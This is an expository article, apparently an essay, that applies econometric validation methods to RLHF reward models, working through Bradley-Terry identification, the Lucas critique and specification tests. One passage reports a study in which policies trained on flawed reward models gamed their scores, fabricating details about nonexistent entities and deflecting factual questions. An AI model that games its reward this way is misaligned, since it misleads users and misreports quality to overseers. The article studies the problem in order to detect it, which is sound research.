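# Testing AI reward models with the validation methods of structural econometrics

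## What is a reward model, and in what sense does it estimate preferences?

A reward model is a statistical model that scores the responses an AI system might give to a prompt. Developers fit it to human judgments, usually records in which someone marked the better of two responses to the same prompt. They then use the scores to train the system or to choose among its outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After their first training, language models only continue a text, and RLHF did much to turn them into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

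Economists have done something close to the first half of this since the early 1970s. They use records of people's choices, such as whether they took a bus or a car, to estimate how much weight people gave to cost and travel time. From those weights they forecast what people would do if fares rose or a new railway opened. Because such forecasts can be wrong, economists have developed methods for catching a bad preference model before anyone acts on it. Reward models have been developed with much less of this testing. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained that finished language models were heavily scrutinised, while developers seldom published or rigorously evaluated the reward models used to train them.

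### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline in three stages. A developer starts with a language model that has learned to predict the next word over a huge body of text, and first trains it to imitate good answers written by people. But good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is seldom one correct answer to imitate. People often find it much easier to say which of two responses is better. So in the second stage the developer collects such comparisons and fits the reward model to them. In the third, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

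PRISM, a public collection of such judgments from 1,500 people in 75 countries, includes a question about who is president of South Africa. One language model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another, GPT-4, answered that Cyril Ramaphosa was president as of its last update and advised checking recent sources. In a hypothetical comparison by ten people, eight prefer the second answer.

To turn that split into scores, write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The standard reward model rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

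$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers the first response. It depends only on the gap between the two scores. This gap equals the log-odds of the preference, so the probability is one half when the scores are equal.

Fitting the model means finding the scores under which the recorded judgments are most probable. With $n$ comparisons, each with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, the developer maximises the log-likelihood

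$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

For the two answers about South Africa, the sum is $8\log\sigma(d)+2\log\sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is the score of the longer answer minus that of the shorter. The sum is −6.93 at $d=0$ and −6.49 at $d=3$. Its maximum is −5.00, at $d=\log 4\approx 1.39$, where the formula gives the longer answer an 80% chance of winning. Because the sum depends only on the difference between the scores, scores of 1.39 and 0 fit exactly as well as scores of 101.39 and 100, so the comparisons do not fully determine the reward.

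A reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged, so developers don't fit a separate score for each response. They usually take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. If they train only this new layer, the score is a weighted sum of features that the network computes from the text (5,120 of them in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's language model). The estimation is then a logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two responses being compared, as Liu and colleagues point out. In practice, developers train the whole network at once, so the features change along with their weights.

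The third stage changes the language model itself. Machine-learning researchers call the model in training the policy, a word that economists keep for taxes, subsidies and other interventions. Developers choose the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

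where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from the first stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that starting point, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because scores become unreliable on responses unlike those the judges saw, and without it training drifts towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate.

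The exact solution to this problem is a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. Suppose the starting model gives the longer answer 20% of the time and the shorter one 80%. With $\tau=1$, the score gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, so the trained policy gives it half the time. This raises the expected score by 0.42 and incurs a penalty of 0.22. Giving the longer answer 80% of the time would raise the score by 0.83 but incur a penalty of 0.83, leaving no net gain. If the developer cuts $\tau$ to 0.25, the odds rise to 256 times those of the starting model, and the policy gives the longer answer about 98% of the time, although only a modest majority of the ten judges preferred it.

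Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above to express the reward as $\tau$ times the log of the ratio of trained to starting probabilities, plus a term that cancels in comparisons, and substitutes this into the Bradley-Terry likelihood. DPO still assumes one underlying utility and the same link between utility and choice, so doubts about the choice model apply to it too.

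### The same formula in economics

Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the Bradley-Terry formula is also the binary logit model, which economists use for choices between two options. Economists derive it from a random utility model, in which a person gets utility $v_j+\varepsilon_j$ from each option $j$ and chooses the option with the highest utility. Here $v_j$ depends on things the analyst can observe and $\varepsilon_j$ on things only the person knows, so the choice looks random to the analyst but not to the person. If the $\varepsilon_j$ are independent draws from a type 1 extreme value (Gumbel) distribution with scale one, the probability of choosing $j$ is $e^{v_j}/\sum_k e^{v_k}$. With two options and $v$ interpreted as reward, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

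The derivation provides an interpretation of the eight-to-two split, which the formula alone does not. On the economists' account, the two judges who preferred "Jacob Zuma" had reasons that the model does not capture, perhaps a taste for short answers. Another possible account is that they made a mistake. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this second interpretation to an early machine-learning method for inferring rewards, which treated the randomness in people's choices as error. For a single comparison, the likelihood is the same on either account, but a developer ought to respond differently, since one would want to respect a taste and correct a mistake.

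The two fields share a good deal of history. In 1972 the economist Daniel McFadden circulated the logit model for choices among several options in a working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. He later recalled in Access Magazine that he had built it on the work of Thurstone, Marschak and Luce and tried it out on travel in Pittsburgh. In 1987 John Rust extended the model to sequences of decisions in which today's choice affects tomorrow's options, and applied it to the decision of when to replace a bus engine. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed much the same problem for machines, inferring the reward an expert pursues from the expert's behaviour, and called it inverse reinforcement learning. Brian Ziebart and colleagues gave it a probabilistic form between 2008 and 2010. They started from the principle of maximum entropy, without mentioning hidden utilities,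 and arrived at a model that Rawat and Rust call nearly isomorphic to Rust's. Their model correctly predicted nearly 80% of taxi drivers' routes in a holdout sample, also from Pittsburgh. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that an agent could be trained from comparisons without a hand-written reward, and in 2022 OpenAI applied the full pipeline to language models with InstructGPT.

Despite this relationship, Lambert and colleagues found that writing on RLHF rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning, which they attribute to RLHF's origins in engineering. Rawat also sees a difference in purpose, since developers use RLHF to get an objective they can optimise, not to explain anyone's behaviour.

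A reward model can be described as a classifier or as a random utility model, and the meaning of its scores depends on which description is right. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, remarked that analysts can use, or misuse, the logit formula without any theory of choice. Used that way, a reward model is a classifier that predicts which response a judge will choose, and its scores matter only as a step toward that prediction. As a random utility model, it estimates how much people value the responses. The fitted numbers are identical in both cases, so fitting the model cannot show which description is right. Lambert and colleagues chose the term "reward model" to signal a training target and to avoid suggesting an accurate picture of human values. Rawat will not treat optimising a learned reward as an analysis of people's welfare unless the reward has what economists call a structural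 interpretation.

### Structural models and the Lucas critique

A structural model has parameters that describe the preferences, beliefs or constraints behind behaviour, while a reduced-form model summarises the behaviour itself. Either may fit existing data well, and the difference shows when conditions change. To forecast the effect of an untried intervention, an economist needs parameters that the intervention will not change. This requirement is called structural invariance, and Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, trace it to Jacob Marschak in 1953 and Robert Lucas in 1976.

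Lucas was criticizing the large forecasting models of his day. They contained a relation between inflation and unemployment, estimated from years in which high inflation had gone with low unemployment. Lucas argued that this relation depended on what workers and firms expected. If a government raised inflation on purpose to reduce unemployment, people would come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the relation would shift. The regression could therefore fit past data well and still mispredict the effect of the policy.

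Structural work tries to estimate the preferences behind such relations. Denmark has long taxed new cars at some of the highest rates in the world, with little variation over time, so there is hardly any record of what Danes do when the tax is low. Rawat and Rust describe how Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate what they value, then computed how the market would settle under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. These predictions assume that people's tastes in cars would stay the same when the taxes changed.

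Inverse reinforcement learning had the same difficulty with robots. A simulated four-legged ant learned to walk from demonstrations, using a method whose learned reward depended on how the ant's body moved. When researchers disabled two of its legs, the ant failed completely. With a method designed to separate the reward from the body's dynamics, it could learn a new crawling gait.

Training a policy on a reward model is an intervention in this sense. The judges compared responses from an earlier model that had not been trained against this reward model. In those responses, confident, specific answers may usually have been good ones, and a reward model that scores specifics highly will then predict the judgments well. Training changes how the responses are produced. The policy now produces specifics because they raise its score, whether or not it has the knowledge to support them, so the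 association between detail and quality can fail, as Lucas's relation did. This can happen even if the judges' preferences, which correspond to the structural parameter, stay the same, because the reward model may have captured a correlate of those preferences instead.

In Liu and colleagues' statistical account, a reward model learns from one distribution of prompts and responses, and the trained policy produces another, which may favour responses that were rare or absent in the comparison data. Good prediction on the first distribution does not guarantee good behaviour on the second. This shift is worse than an ordinary change of population because optimisation selects for high scores, and so favours responses that the reward model scores too highly. A small average error gives little protection if the policy ends up producing the responses with the largest errors.

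Reward models that look equally good by their accuracy can produce policies with quite different faults. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (October 2026) trained policies from three model families on reward models matched for accuracy, and used two further "gold" reward models to stand in for true quality. One reward model gave high scores to confident specifics, and the policies trained on it fabricated details about nonexistent entities in 97% to 100% of test questions. Another favoured displays of diligence, and its policies deflected factual questions 67% to 98% of the time. The gold reward levelled off, and between 41% and 66% of the gain in score was not matched by a gain in gold reward. These percentages are estimates, because the gold models are reward models too.

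### How developers evaluate and use reward models

Accuracy here usually means pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Benchmarks such as RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI first released in 2024, supply prompts with better and worse responses and report how often a reward model ranks them correctly. The measure is easy to compute and understand, but it can't reach 100% when judges disagree about the same comparison. On the South Africa question, no reward model could match more than eight of the ten judgments.

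Pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between scores, which affects training. If one reward model scores the longer answer 0.1 above the shorter one and another scores it 5 above, both have the same 80% pairwise accuracy on this question. With $\tau=1$ and the same starting model, the first would lead to a policy that gives the longer answer 22% of the time, and the second to one that gives it 97% of the time. Evidence on how well benchmark scores predict the results of training is mixed, but the arithmetic alone gives some reason for caution.

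Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XChoice*, raise a similar objection to using match rates to judge language models that imitate human decisions. They had five language models plan the day for people described in the American Time Use Survey, fitted the same utility model to the real and imitated days of 4,307 respondents, and compared the estimated weights. Claude 3.7 came closest on time spent working, with a cosine similarity of 0.78 to the human weights (1 would mean an identical pattern), while Qwen 2.5 had negative similarity on all three activities compared. Citing Lucas, they also shifted the mix of personal characteristics in the data to see whether the weights changed. Invariance is the right property to test, but this is a fairly weak test of it, since none of the people surveyed faced a new situation.

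In 2026 developers use reward models both during and after training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contrasts the two uses: training builds one particular reward into the language model, whereas scoring several candidate outputs at the time of use leaves the model broadly capable and applies preferences at the end. The most common way to do this after training is best-of-N sampling, in which the system generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score. A larger N makes it more likely that the responses include a good one, but also that they include one whose score is mistakenly high. Under AI feedback, another language model makes the comparisons instead of people, sometimes using a written list of principles, and the reward model then picks up that model's biases.

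Some newer reward models are language models that write out their reasoning before they score a response or choose between responses. Developers often train them by rewarding verdicts that agree with recorded preferences, so researchers still need to check what the verdicts measure, even when the written reasoning is persuasive.

For mathematics and much programming, developers can avoid learned rewards by having a program check the final answer or run the code, and using the result as the reward. Liu and colleagues regard this as a complement to RLHF. Automatic checks work only where there is something objective to check, and even there they cover a narrow part of quality. Someone still has to judge whether advice is helpful, an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable, and learned rewards are hardest to replace and hardest to verify for such tasks.

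### Four checks from econometrics

Economists have four main ways to check whether an estimated preference model can be trusted. In a specification test, the analyst looks for evidence against one of the model's assumptions. An example is the logit property that adding a third option leaves the relative odds of the first two unchanged, which Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, thought quite unrealistic in many situations. In an overidentification test, the analyst has more sources of evidence about the same parameters than estimation requires and checks whether they agree. In a nonrandom holdout, the analyst withholds data gathered under different conditions, ideally one arm of a randomised experiment, and checks whether a model fitted to the rest can predict them. In a policy experiment, someone acts on the model's recommendation and measures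 the outcome without relying on the model.

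## How much can comparisons reveal about a reward?

A test of a reward model can help only if the data could in principle be used to distinguish a good model from a bad one. Economists call this identification and treat it as a separate question. A reward is identified if it is the only one that would fit unlimited data of a given kind. Collecting more comparisons reduces sampling error, but it cannot separate two rewards that imply the same choices. We assume for now that judges choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, so that questions about identification stay separate from doubts about the choice model.

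### What the Bradley-Terry model leaves open

The two answers about South Africa could have scores of 1.39 and 0 or of 101.39 and 100, because adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change how well the scores fit the comparisons. That number can differ from prompt to prompt, so $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y)+c(x)$ fit equally well for any function $c$. A reward model could score every answer about South Africa 100 points above every answer about cooking, and no comparison would be evidence against it.

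If the noise in judges' choices has a known size and judges compare enough pairs, the comparisons determine the rewards for a prompt's responses up to a constant added to all of them. Unlimited comparisons of two responses reveal the difference between their rewards, and these differences can be added to compare responses that were never paired. For ten responses, this gives nine independent differences and leaves one constant unknown. However, the pairs must link all the responses. If judges compared five short answers with each other and five long ones with each other, but never a short one with a long one, each group would have its own unknown constant, and the data wouldn't show whether any long answer has a higher reward than any short one.

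The constant usually does no harm in training, because it raises the scores of all responses to a prompt equally and so cancels out of the trained policy's probabilities. It doesn't affect best-of-N sampling either, because all N candidates answer the same prompt. It does matter when someone compares scores between prompts, for example to find the topics on which a system does worst, or to withhold any answer that scores below a fixed threshold.

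The zero point of the scores also matters when someone adjusts only some of them. Suppose a developer discourages long answers by halving their scores. If the longer answer about South Africa scores 1.39 and the shorter one 0, the longer answer still leads by 0.69. But with the equivalent scores of 101.39 and 100, halving puts the longer answer 49 points behind. Subtracting a fixed penalty of 0.5 from the longer answer's score would have the same effect in both cases.

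Comparisons also don't determine the size of the noise. If a judge's utility from a response is $v+s\varepsilon$, where $s$ measures the size of the unobserved noise, the probability of preferring the first response is $\sigma\big((v_1-v_2)/s\big)$. Doubling both the utilities and $s$ changes nothing observable. Researchers usually set $s$ to one, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) do for rewards inferred from behaviour in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. A score gap of 1.39 therefore means a utility gap 1.39 times the size of the noise.

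Suppose a panel of experts values the two answers exactly as the original judges did, but with half the noise. They would prefer the longer answer 94% of the time instead of 80%, and a reward model fitted to their choices would show a gap of 2.77. With $\tau=1$ and the same starting model, the trained policy would give the longer answer 80% of the time instead of 50%. A developer can undo this by doubling $\tau$, but no single value of $\tau$ can correct for noise that varies between prompts. If judges are consistent about some prompts and erratic about others, training favors the preferred answer most strongly where judges are most consistent, whether or not the difference in quality is largest there.

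### The machine-replacement example

Rawat illustrates the free constant with the decision of when to replace an engine, which Rust had studied for buses. An engine has low or high mileage, and the owner either keeps it or replaces it. Mileage corresponds to the prompt and the owner's action to the response. The owner makes each decision without considering later ones.

The starting policy keeps a low-mileage engine 60% of the time and a high-mileage one 40% of the time. With the true rewards in the table below and $\tau=0.5$, the best policy under the penalised objective keeps them 97% and 73% of the time. Rawat then derives a reward from the two policies, using the same formula as DPO.

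| Mileage | Action | True reward | Recovered reward | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 | −0.76 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 | −0.76 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 | +0.10 |

Under both the true and the recovered rewards, keeping the engine is worth 1.5 more than replacing it at low mileage and 0.7 more at high mileage, so both imply the same preference between keeping and replacing at each mileage. But the recovered reward for keeping the engine is slightly lower at low mileage than at high mileage, whereas the true reward is 0.8 higher.

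The shifts come from the term that DPO drops because it cancels in comparisons. That term depends on how often the starting policy took each action, so a different starting policy would have produced different shifts from the same preferences. Ranking prompts by the rewards implicit in a DPO-trained model therefore partly measures the starting policy.

### Noise that varies between responses

Judges may split evenly on a response because it is middling, or because half of them love it and half hate it. The Bradley-Terry model has no way to express the difference, since it gives every response the same amount of noise. Some newer reward models therefore estimate two numbers for each response, a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. If utilities follow normal distributions, the probability that a judge prefers the first response is

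$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that pairwise preferences cannot determine both the mean and the standard deviation of a response's reward. Adding a constant to every mean doesn't change the preference probabilities, and neither does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Because judges compare responses only within a prompt, that multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt. For example, an 80% preference fits a mean gap of 0.84 with a combined standard deviation of 1 and a gap of 8.4 with a standard deviation of 10 equally well.

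How much we can learn about relative noise from the data depends on how many responses to each prompt judges compare. Two responses give only one probability, which is too few to determine the unknowns. If judges compare five responses in all possible pairs, there are ten probabilities for eight unknowns once the reward's level and scale are fixed, so the relative noise may be recoverable. But this would depend heavily on the noise being normally distributed, and developers rarely have such data.

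Fang and colleagues' remedy is to add judgments of single responses against two fixed standards. Suppose a judge also reports whether each response is at least acceptable and whether it is at least good, and place those two thresholds at $t_1$ and $t_2$ on the utility scale. If a share $q_1$ of judgments put the response above the first threshold and $q_2$ above the second, let $z_1=\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ and $z_2=\Phi^{-1}(q_2)$. Then

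$$s=\frac{t_2-t_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r=t_1+s\,z_1.$$

If the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1, a response that half the judges call good has a mean of 1. If 84% find one such response acceptable, its standard deviation is about 1. If only 69% find another acceptable, its standard deviation is about 2. Judges comparing the two directly would split evenly, which would not reveal the difference in standard deviation.

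In Fang and colleagues' simulations, the model with two anchors recovered both means and variances, while models fitted only to preferences did not. It also did better than the alternatives on four real datasets in which judges often disagree, and in training and best-of-N selection. But the anchors in those experiments came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. They fix the level and scale relative to those scorers, which makes the estimates unique even if the scorers are wrong. With human anchors, the method would need "acceptable" to mean the same thing for a poem as for a medical question.

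### Responses that nobody compared

Everything so far concerns responses that judges have seen. Comparisons place no limit on the reward outside the support of the data, which is the range of prompts and responses the data covers.

Imagine two reward models fitted to comparisons in which no response is longer than 300 words. Both score the content in the same way and add a point for every 100 words up to 300. Beyond that, the first adds nothing, while the second keeps adding a point per 100 words. The held-out comparisons come from the same source, so both models assign the same probability to every recorded choice and have the same accuracy, say 72%. The developer could redraw the split between fitting and test data any number of times without finding a difference between them.

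We can now use each reward model to train a policy that can answer a prompt in 300 words or, with equally good content, in 700. The starting model gives the long version 2% of the time. The first reward model gives both versions the same score, so with $\tau=1$ the trained policy still gives the long version 2% of the time. The second scores the long version four points higher, so the trained policy gives it 53% of the time with $\tau=1$ and 98% of the time with $\tau=0.5$. The comparisons could not have shown whether users would be glad of the extra 400 words.

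Real reward models still score such responses. The scores come from the form of the model, the features it learned in pretraining and the details of fitting. A developer who assumes that reward is linear in length can calculate the reward for a 700-word response, but the result depends on that assumption. Economists often rely on assumptions like this, and they can be reasonable, but a large neural network is harder to deal with because nobody has written down the assumption behind its scores.

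Gaps in the middle of the data can also lead a reward model to score detail as if it were quality. If every detailed response that judges saw was correct and every vague one was wrong, the comparisons identify the combined value of detail and correctness, but not how much each contributes. A reward model that scores only detail then fits the comparisons perfectly, because judges never saw a response that was detailed and wrong.

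For learning from logged decisions under this kind of ignorance, Rawat describes a principle called pessimism, in which the learner subtracts from each estimated value a penalty that grows as the data become thinner. A pessimistic developer would mark down the 700-word answer under either reward model. This guards against overestimating the answer's value, but if long answers really are better, the developer won't find out. Rawat also reports a theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues showing that when the best policy makes choices that are absent from the logs, no algorithm is guaranteed to do better than the policy that produced the logs.

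### When a choice affects what comes next

Comparisons are more ambiguous when people choose based on what they expect to happen later. A judge may prefer an assistant that asks a clarifying question because they like being asked, or only because they expect a better answer afterward. If a later system can give the better answer without asking, the two explanations imply different preferences.

Economists and machine-learning researchers have worked out what behaviour reveals in such cases. Let $s$ now stand for the state a person is in, $a$ for the action chosen, $s'$ for the state that follows and $\beta$ for the weight given to the next period relative to this one. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, the reward

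$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

produces the same behaviour as $r$. The change credits the person with $\Phi(s)$ now and deducts the discounted value of the next credit, which then arrives one period later. Over time all the later terms cancel, so every course of action starting from $s$ gains exactly $\Phi(s)$, and none becomes more attractive than another.

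Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that behaviour leaves essentially nothing else undetermined if the analyst knows $\beta$ and how states follow from actions, as Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Cao and colleagues gave the corresponding result for inverse reinforcement learning in 2021. Rawat also cites work by Skalse and colleagues among the results showing that many rewards can explain the same behaviour or preferences.

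If $\beta=0$, this is again the free constant for each prompt. Otherwise the last term depends on the action, so behaviour does not even identify the difference in reward between two actions in the same state. Suppose the owner in the engine example now looks ahead, with Rawat's true rewards unchanged, $\beta=0.9$ and a noise scale of one. Suppose also that a kept engine always has high mileage next period and a replaced one has low mileage. Setting $\Phi$ to 0 at low mileage and 1 at high mileage gives an alternative reward function, in which the reward for keeping a low-mileage engine is 0.1 instead of 1.0 and the reward for replacing a high-mileage one is 0.5 instead of −0.5. Under both reward functions, owners keep 74% of low-mileage engines and 56% of high-mileage ones.

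The next table gives the share of low-mileage engines that owners would keep under each reward if circumstances changed.

| Circumstances | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | 74% | 74% |
| A bonus of 1 for every replacement | 54% | 54% |
| Low-mileage engines stop wearing out | 82% | 65% |

The bonus adds the same amount to both rewards, so they still differ only by the terms that cancel. Those terms no longer cancel when low-mileage engines stop wearing out. Keeping and replacing then lead to the same state, so only their immediate rewards matter, and these differ by 1.5 under one reward and 0.6 under the other. We would expect owners to keep more engines than before under one reward and fewer under the other, and the original behaviour gives no reason to prefer either forecast.

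### Which predictions survive

The bonus is an example of a more general result. Even when many rewards fit the data, they may all give the same counterfactual prediction. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, derive the conditions under which this happens. The prediction is the same under all of them when the intervention adds amounts fixed in advance to people's payoffs or removes one of their options. It generally differs between them when the intervention changes payoffs by a percentage, changes how actions affect later states, or gives one group the preferences of another.

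Kalouptsidi and colleagues' main empirical case is American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops and pay a cost when they change the use of a field. Paul Scott's earlier model set some of these costs to zero because land-use data could not identify them all. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added farmland resale prices to measure the value of owning a field, and with this extra data they rejected the zeros. Both versions of the model still gave the same forecast of how land use would respond in the long run to a lasting change in crop returns. Their forecasts for an increase in replanting costs, such as a fertiliser tax might cause, differed and could even go in opposite directions. Checking the crop-returns forecast against events therefore could not show which version was more accurate about replanting costs.

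Van der Laan and colleagues similarly show that the difference in value between two policies is the same under every reward that fits the behaviour, as long as the discount factor and the way states follow from actions don't change. If either changes, the comparison generally depends on which reward is the true one. If neither does, an analyst can compare the policies using the log of each action's observed probability in place of its reward. Kalouptsidi and colleagues caution that even a forecast of behaviour that holds under every reward may not determine how much better or worse off people would be.

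Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that more predictions remain valid in models of one-off choices than in dynamic models. Most reward models are of the first kind, since they score a single response to a prompt. A developer can safely predict how judges' choices would change if a fixed length penalty were added or one candidate were removed from a list. The dynamic results are relevant when developers infer rewards from step-by-step behaviour, such as the actions of someone booking a trip or fixing a program.

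Economists usually choose among the equivalent rewards by assuming a value for the reward of one action in every state. Kang calls this a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is right for fitting observed behaviour, because every set of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that satisfies the condition. But the choice matters for prediction in a changed environment, which is why Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". In the engine example, assuming that a replacement costs 0.5 at any mileage selects the original reward. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that the scrap value of the old engine may depend on its mileage. If it does, the assumption is wrong, and so is the forecast for engines that stop wearing out.

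Varied data are a better solution when they are available. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing the same person in two environments can identify the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. Without such data, an analyst can still work out the range of forecasts that the available data allow. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, studies how much this approach can reveal about predictions that the data do not settle. A rough equivalent for reward models would be to train policies on several models that fit equally well but extrapolate differently, and see which conclusions hold for all of them.

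### Errors that the same data cannot expose

Any test that uses only the comparisons checks the probabilities implied by a reward model against the judges' choices. Rewards that imply the same probabilities for every pair in the data therefore pass or fail together, however large the sample. Even a perfect fit does not show that a reward is correct. In the dynamic case, for example, using the log of the observed choice probabilities as the reward always reproduces the behaviour exactly, whatever people were trying to achieve.

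A developer with only the original comparisons cannot discover that the model scores every response to a prompt too high or too low by the same amount, or that its scores are large only because the judges were unusually consistent. The first error rarely affects training, and the second matters mainly when consistency varies from topic to topic. Errors on responses unlike any that judges compared are more dangerous, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highly, including such responses. Testing the model on a random held-out part of the data doesn't reveal these errors, since that part has the same gaps as the rest. The developer needs judgments of a different kind, such as comparisons that include 700-word answers or answers that are detailed and wrong.

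## Can the assumptions of the choice model be tested?

So far we have assumed that judges choose as the Bradley-Terry formula describes. The formula restricts what comparison data can look like, so the data can sometimes show that this assumption is wrong. Economists test such assumptions with specification tests, many of which follow a principle that Jerry Hausman set out in 1978. The analyst estimates the same quantity in two ways that should agree if the assumption holds, then checks whether the estimates differ by more than chance would explain. The two estimates can come from different parts of one dataset, as in this section, or from different kinds of feedback.

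### Dropping an option

The assumption tested most often is the logit property that adding a third option leaves the relative odds of the first two unchanged, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In the standard counterexample, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds an identical service with blue buses. We would expect half the commuters to keep driving and the rest to split between the two colours. But logit keeps the ratio of drivers to red-bus riders at one to one, and since the two buses are equally attractive, it predicts a third for each option.

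Something similar can happen when judges pick the best of several responses. In the hypothetical panel, 80% preferred the longer answer about South Africa. If we add a near-copy of that answer, the logit model predicts 44% for each long version and 11% for the short one. But the judges who preferred the short answer have no reason to switch, so its share should stay close to 20%.

McFadden and Hausman (1984), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, remarked that most analysts knew about IIA but kept assuming it. They proposed a test that needs only two ordinary logit estimations. In the bus example, the analyst first estimates the model on all three options. Suppose the weight on a dollar of fare is −0.60, with a standard error of 0.05. She then removes the blue bus and everyone who took it from the data, and re-estimates the model on the remaining choices between car and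 red bus. Suppose the weight is now −0.35, with a standard error of 0.08.

If IIA holds, the remaining commuters chose between car and red bus just as they would have without a blue bus, so both estimates have the same target. If it fails, the first estimate mixes two kinds of choice. Between two nearly identical buses, a small difference in fare moves a lot of people, whereas between bus and car it moves few. The test statistic is

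$$H=(b_s-b_f)^\top (V_s-V_f)^{-1}(b_s-b_f),$$

where $b_f$ and $b_s$ are the estimates from the full set and the subset, and $V_f$ and $V_s$ their variances. We can subtract the variances because the full-set estimate is the most precise one available under IIA, and the extra noise in the other is then uncorrelated with it. Here $H = 0.25^2/(0.08^2-0.05^2)\approx 16$. With one coefficient, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance only 5% of the time. The test does need something like fares that vary between commuters. In a model with only a constant for each option, dropping the blue bus would leave the estimated ratio of cars to red buses unchanged by simple arithmetic.

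Tests of IIA have a poor record, as *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) recounts. The first formal test, from 1977, was biased even in large samples. In simulations, the Hausman-McFadden test and other replacements often rejected IIA when it held and often failed to reject it when it didn't. Economists can instead fit a more general model that contains logit as a special case, but such models are often hard to compute or identify. *Specification test on mixed logit models* (Hahn, Hausman and Lustig, 2020) extends the Hausman-McFadden test to mixed logit, a popular generalisation in which tastes differ between people.

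### Adding up log-odds

Most comparison data offer judges two responses at a time, so there is no third option to take away. But the same response may appear in several comparisons, and Bradley-Terry then restricts how the results fit together. Since each log-odds is a difference between two scores, the log-odds must add up along a chain:

$$\log\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}}=\log\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}}+\log\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}.$$

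Suppose response A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, so each log-odds is 0.847. Under Bradley-Terry the log-odds add, so A should beat C with log-odds of 1.695, or 84.5% of the time. Suppose judges prefer A to C only 70% of the time, and that they made 400 comparisons of each pair. Each observed log-odds has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{400\times 0.7\times 0.3}=0.109$, so the gap between the predicted and observed log-odds for A over C has a standard error of $\sqrt{3}\times 0.109=0.189$. The gap is 0.847, about 4.5 standard errors, so we can reject Bradley-Terry for these responses.

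We can run a Hausman-McFadden test on the same numbers by dropping response B. The model puts A 1.15 above C when fitted to all three pairs, but 0.85 above C when fitted only to the comparisons of A and C. The variances of these estimates are 0.0084 and 0.0119, and the test uses the difference between them, so the estimates are about 5.1 standard errors apart. This is the same discrepancy as before, and the result differs slightly because the standard errors are approximate.

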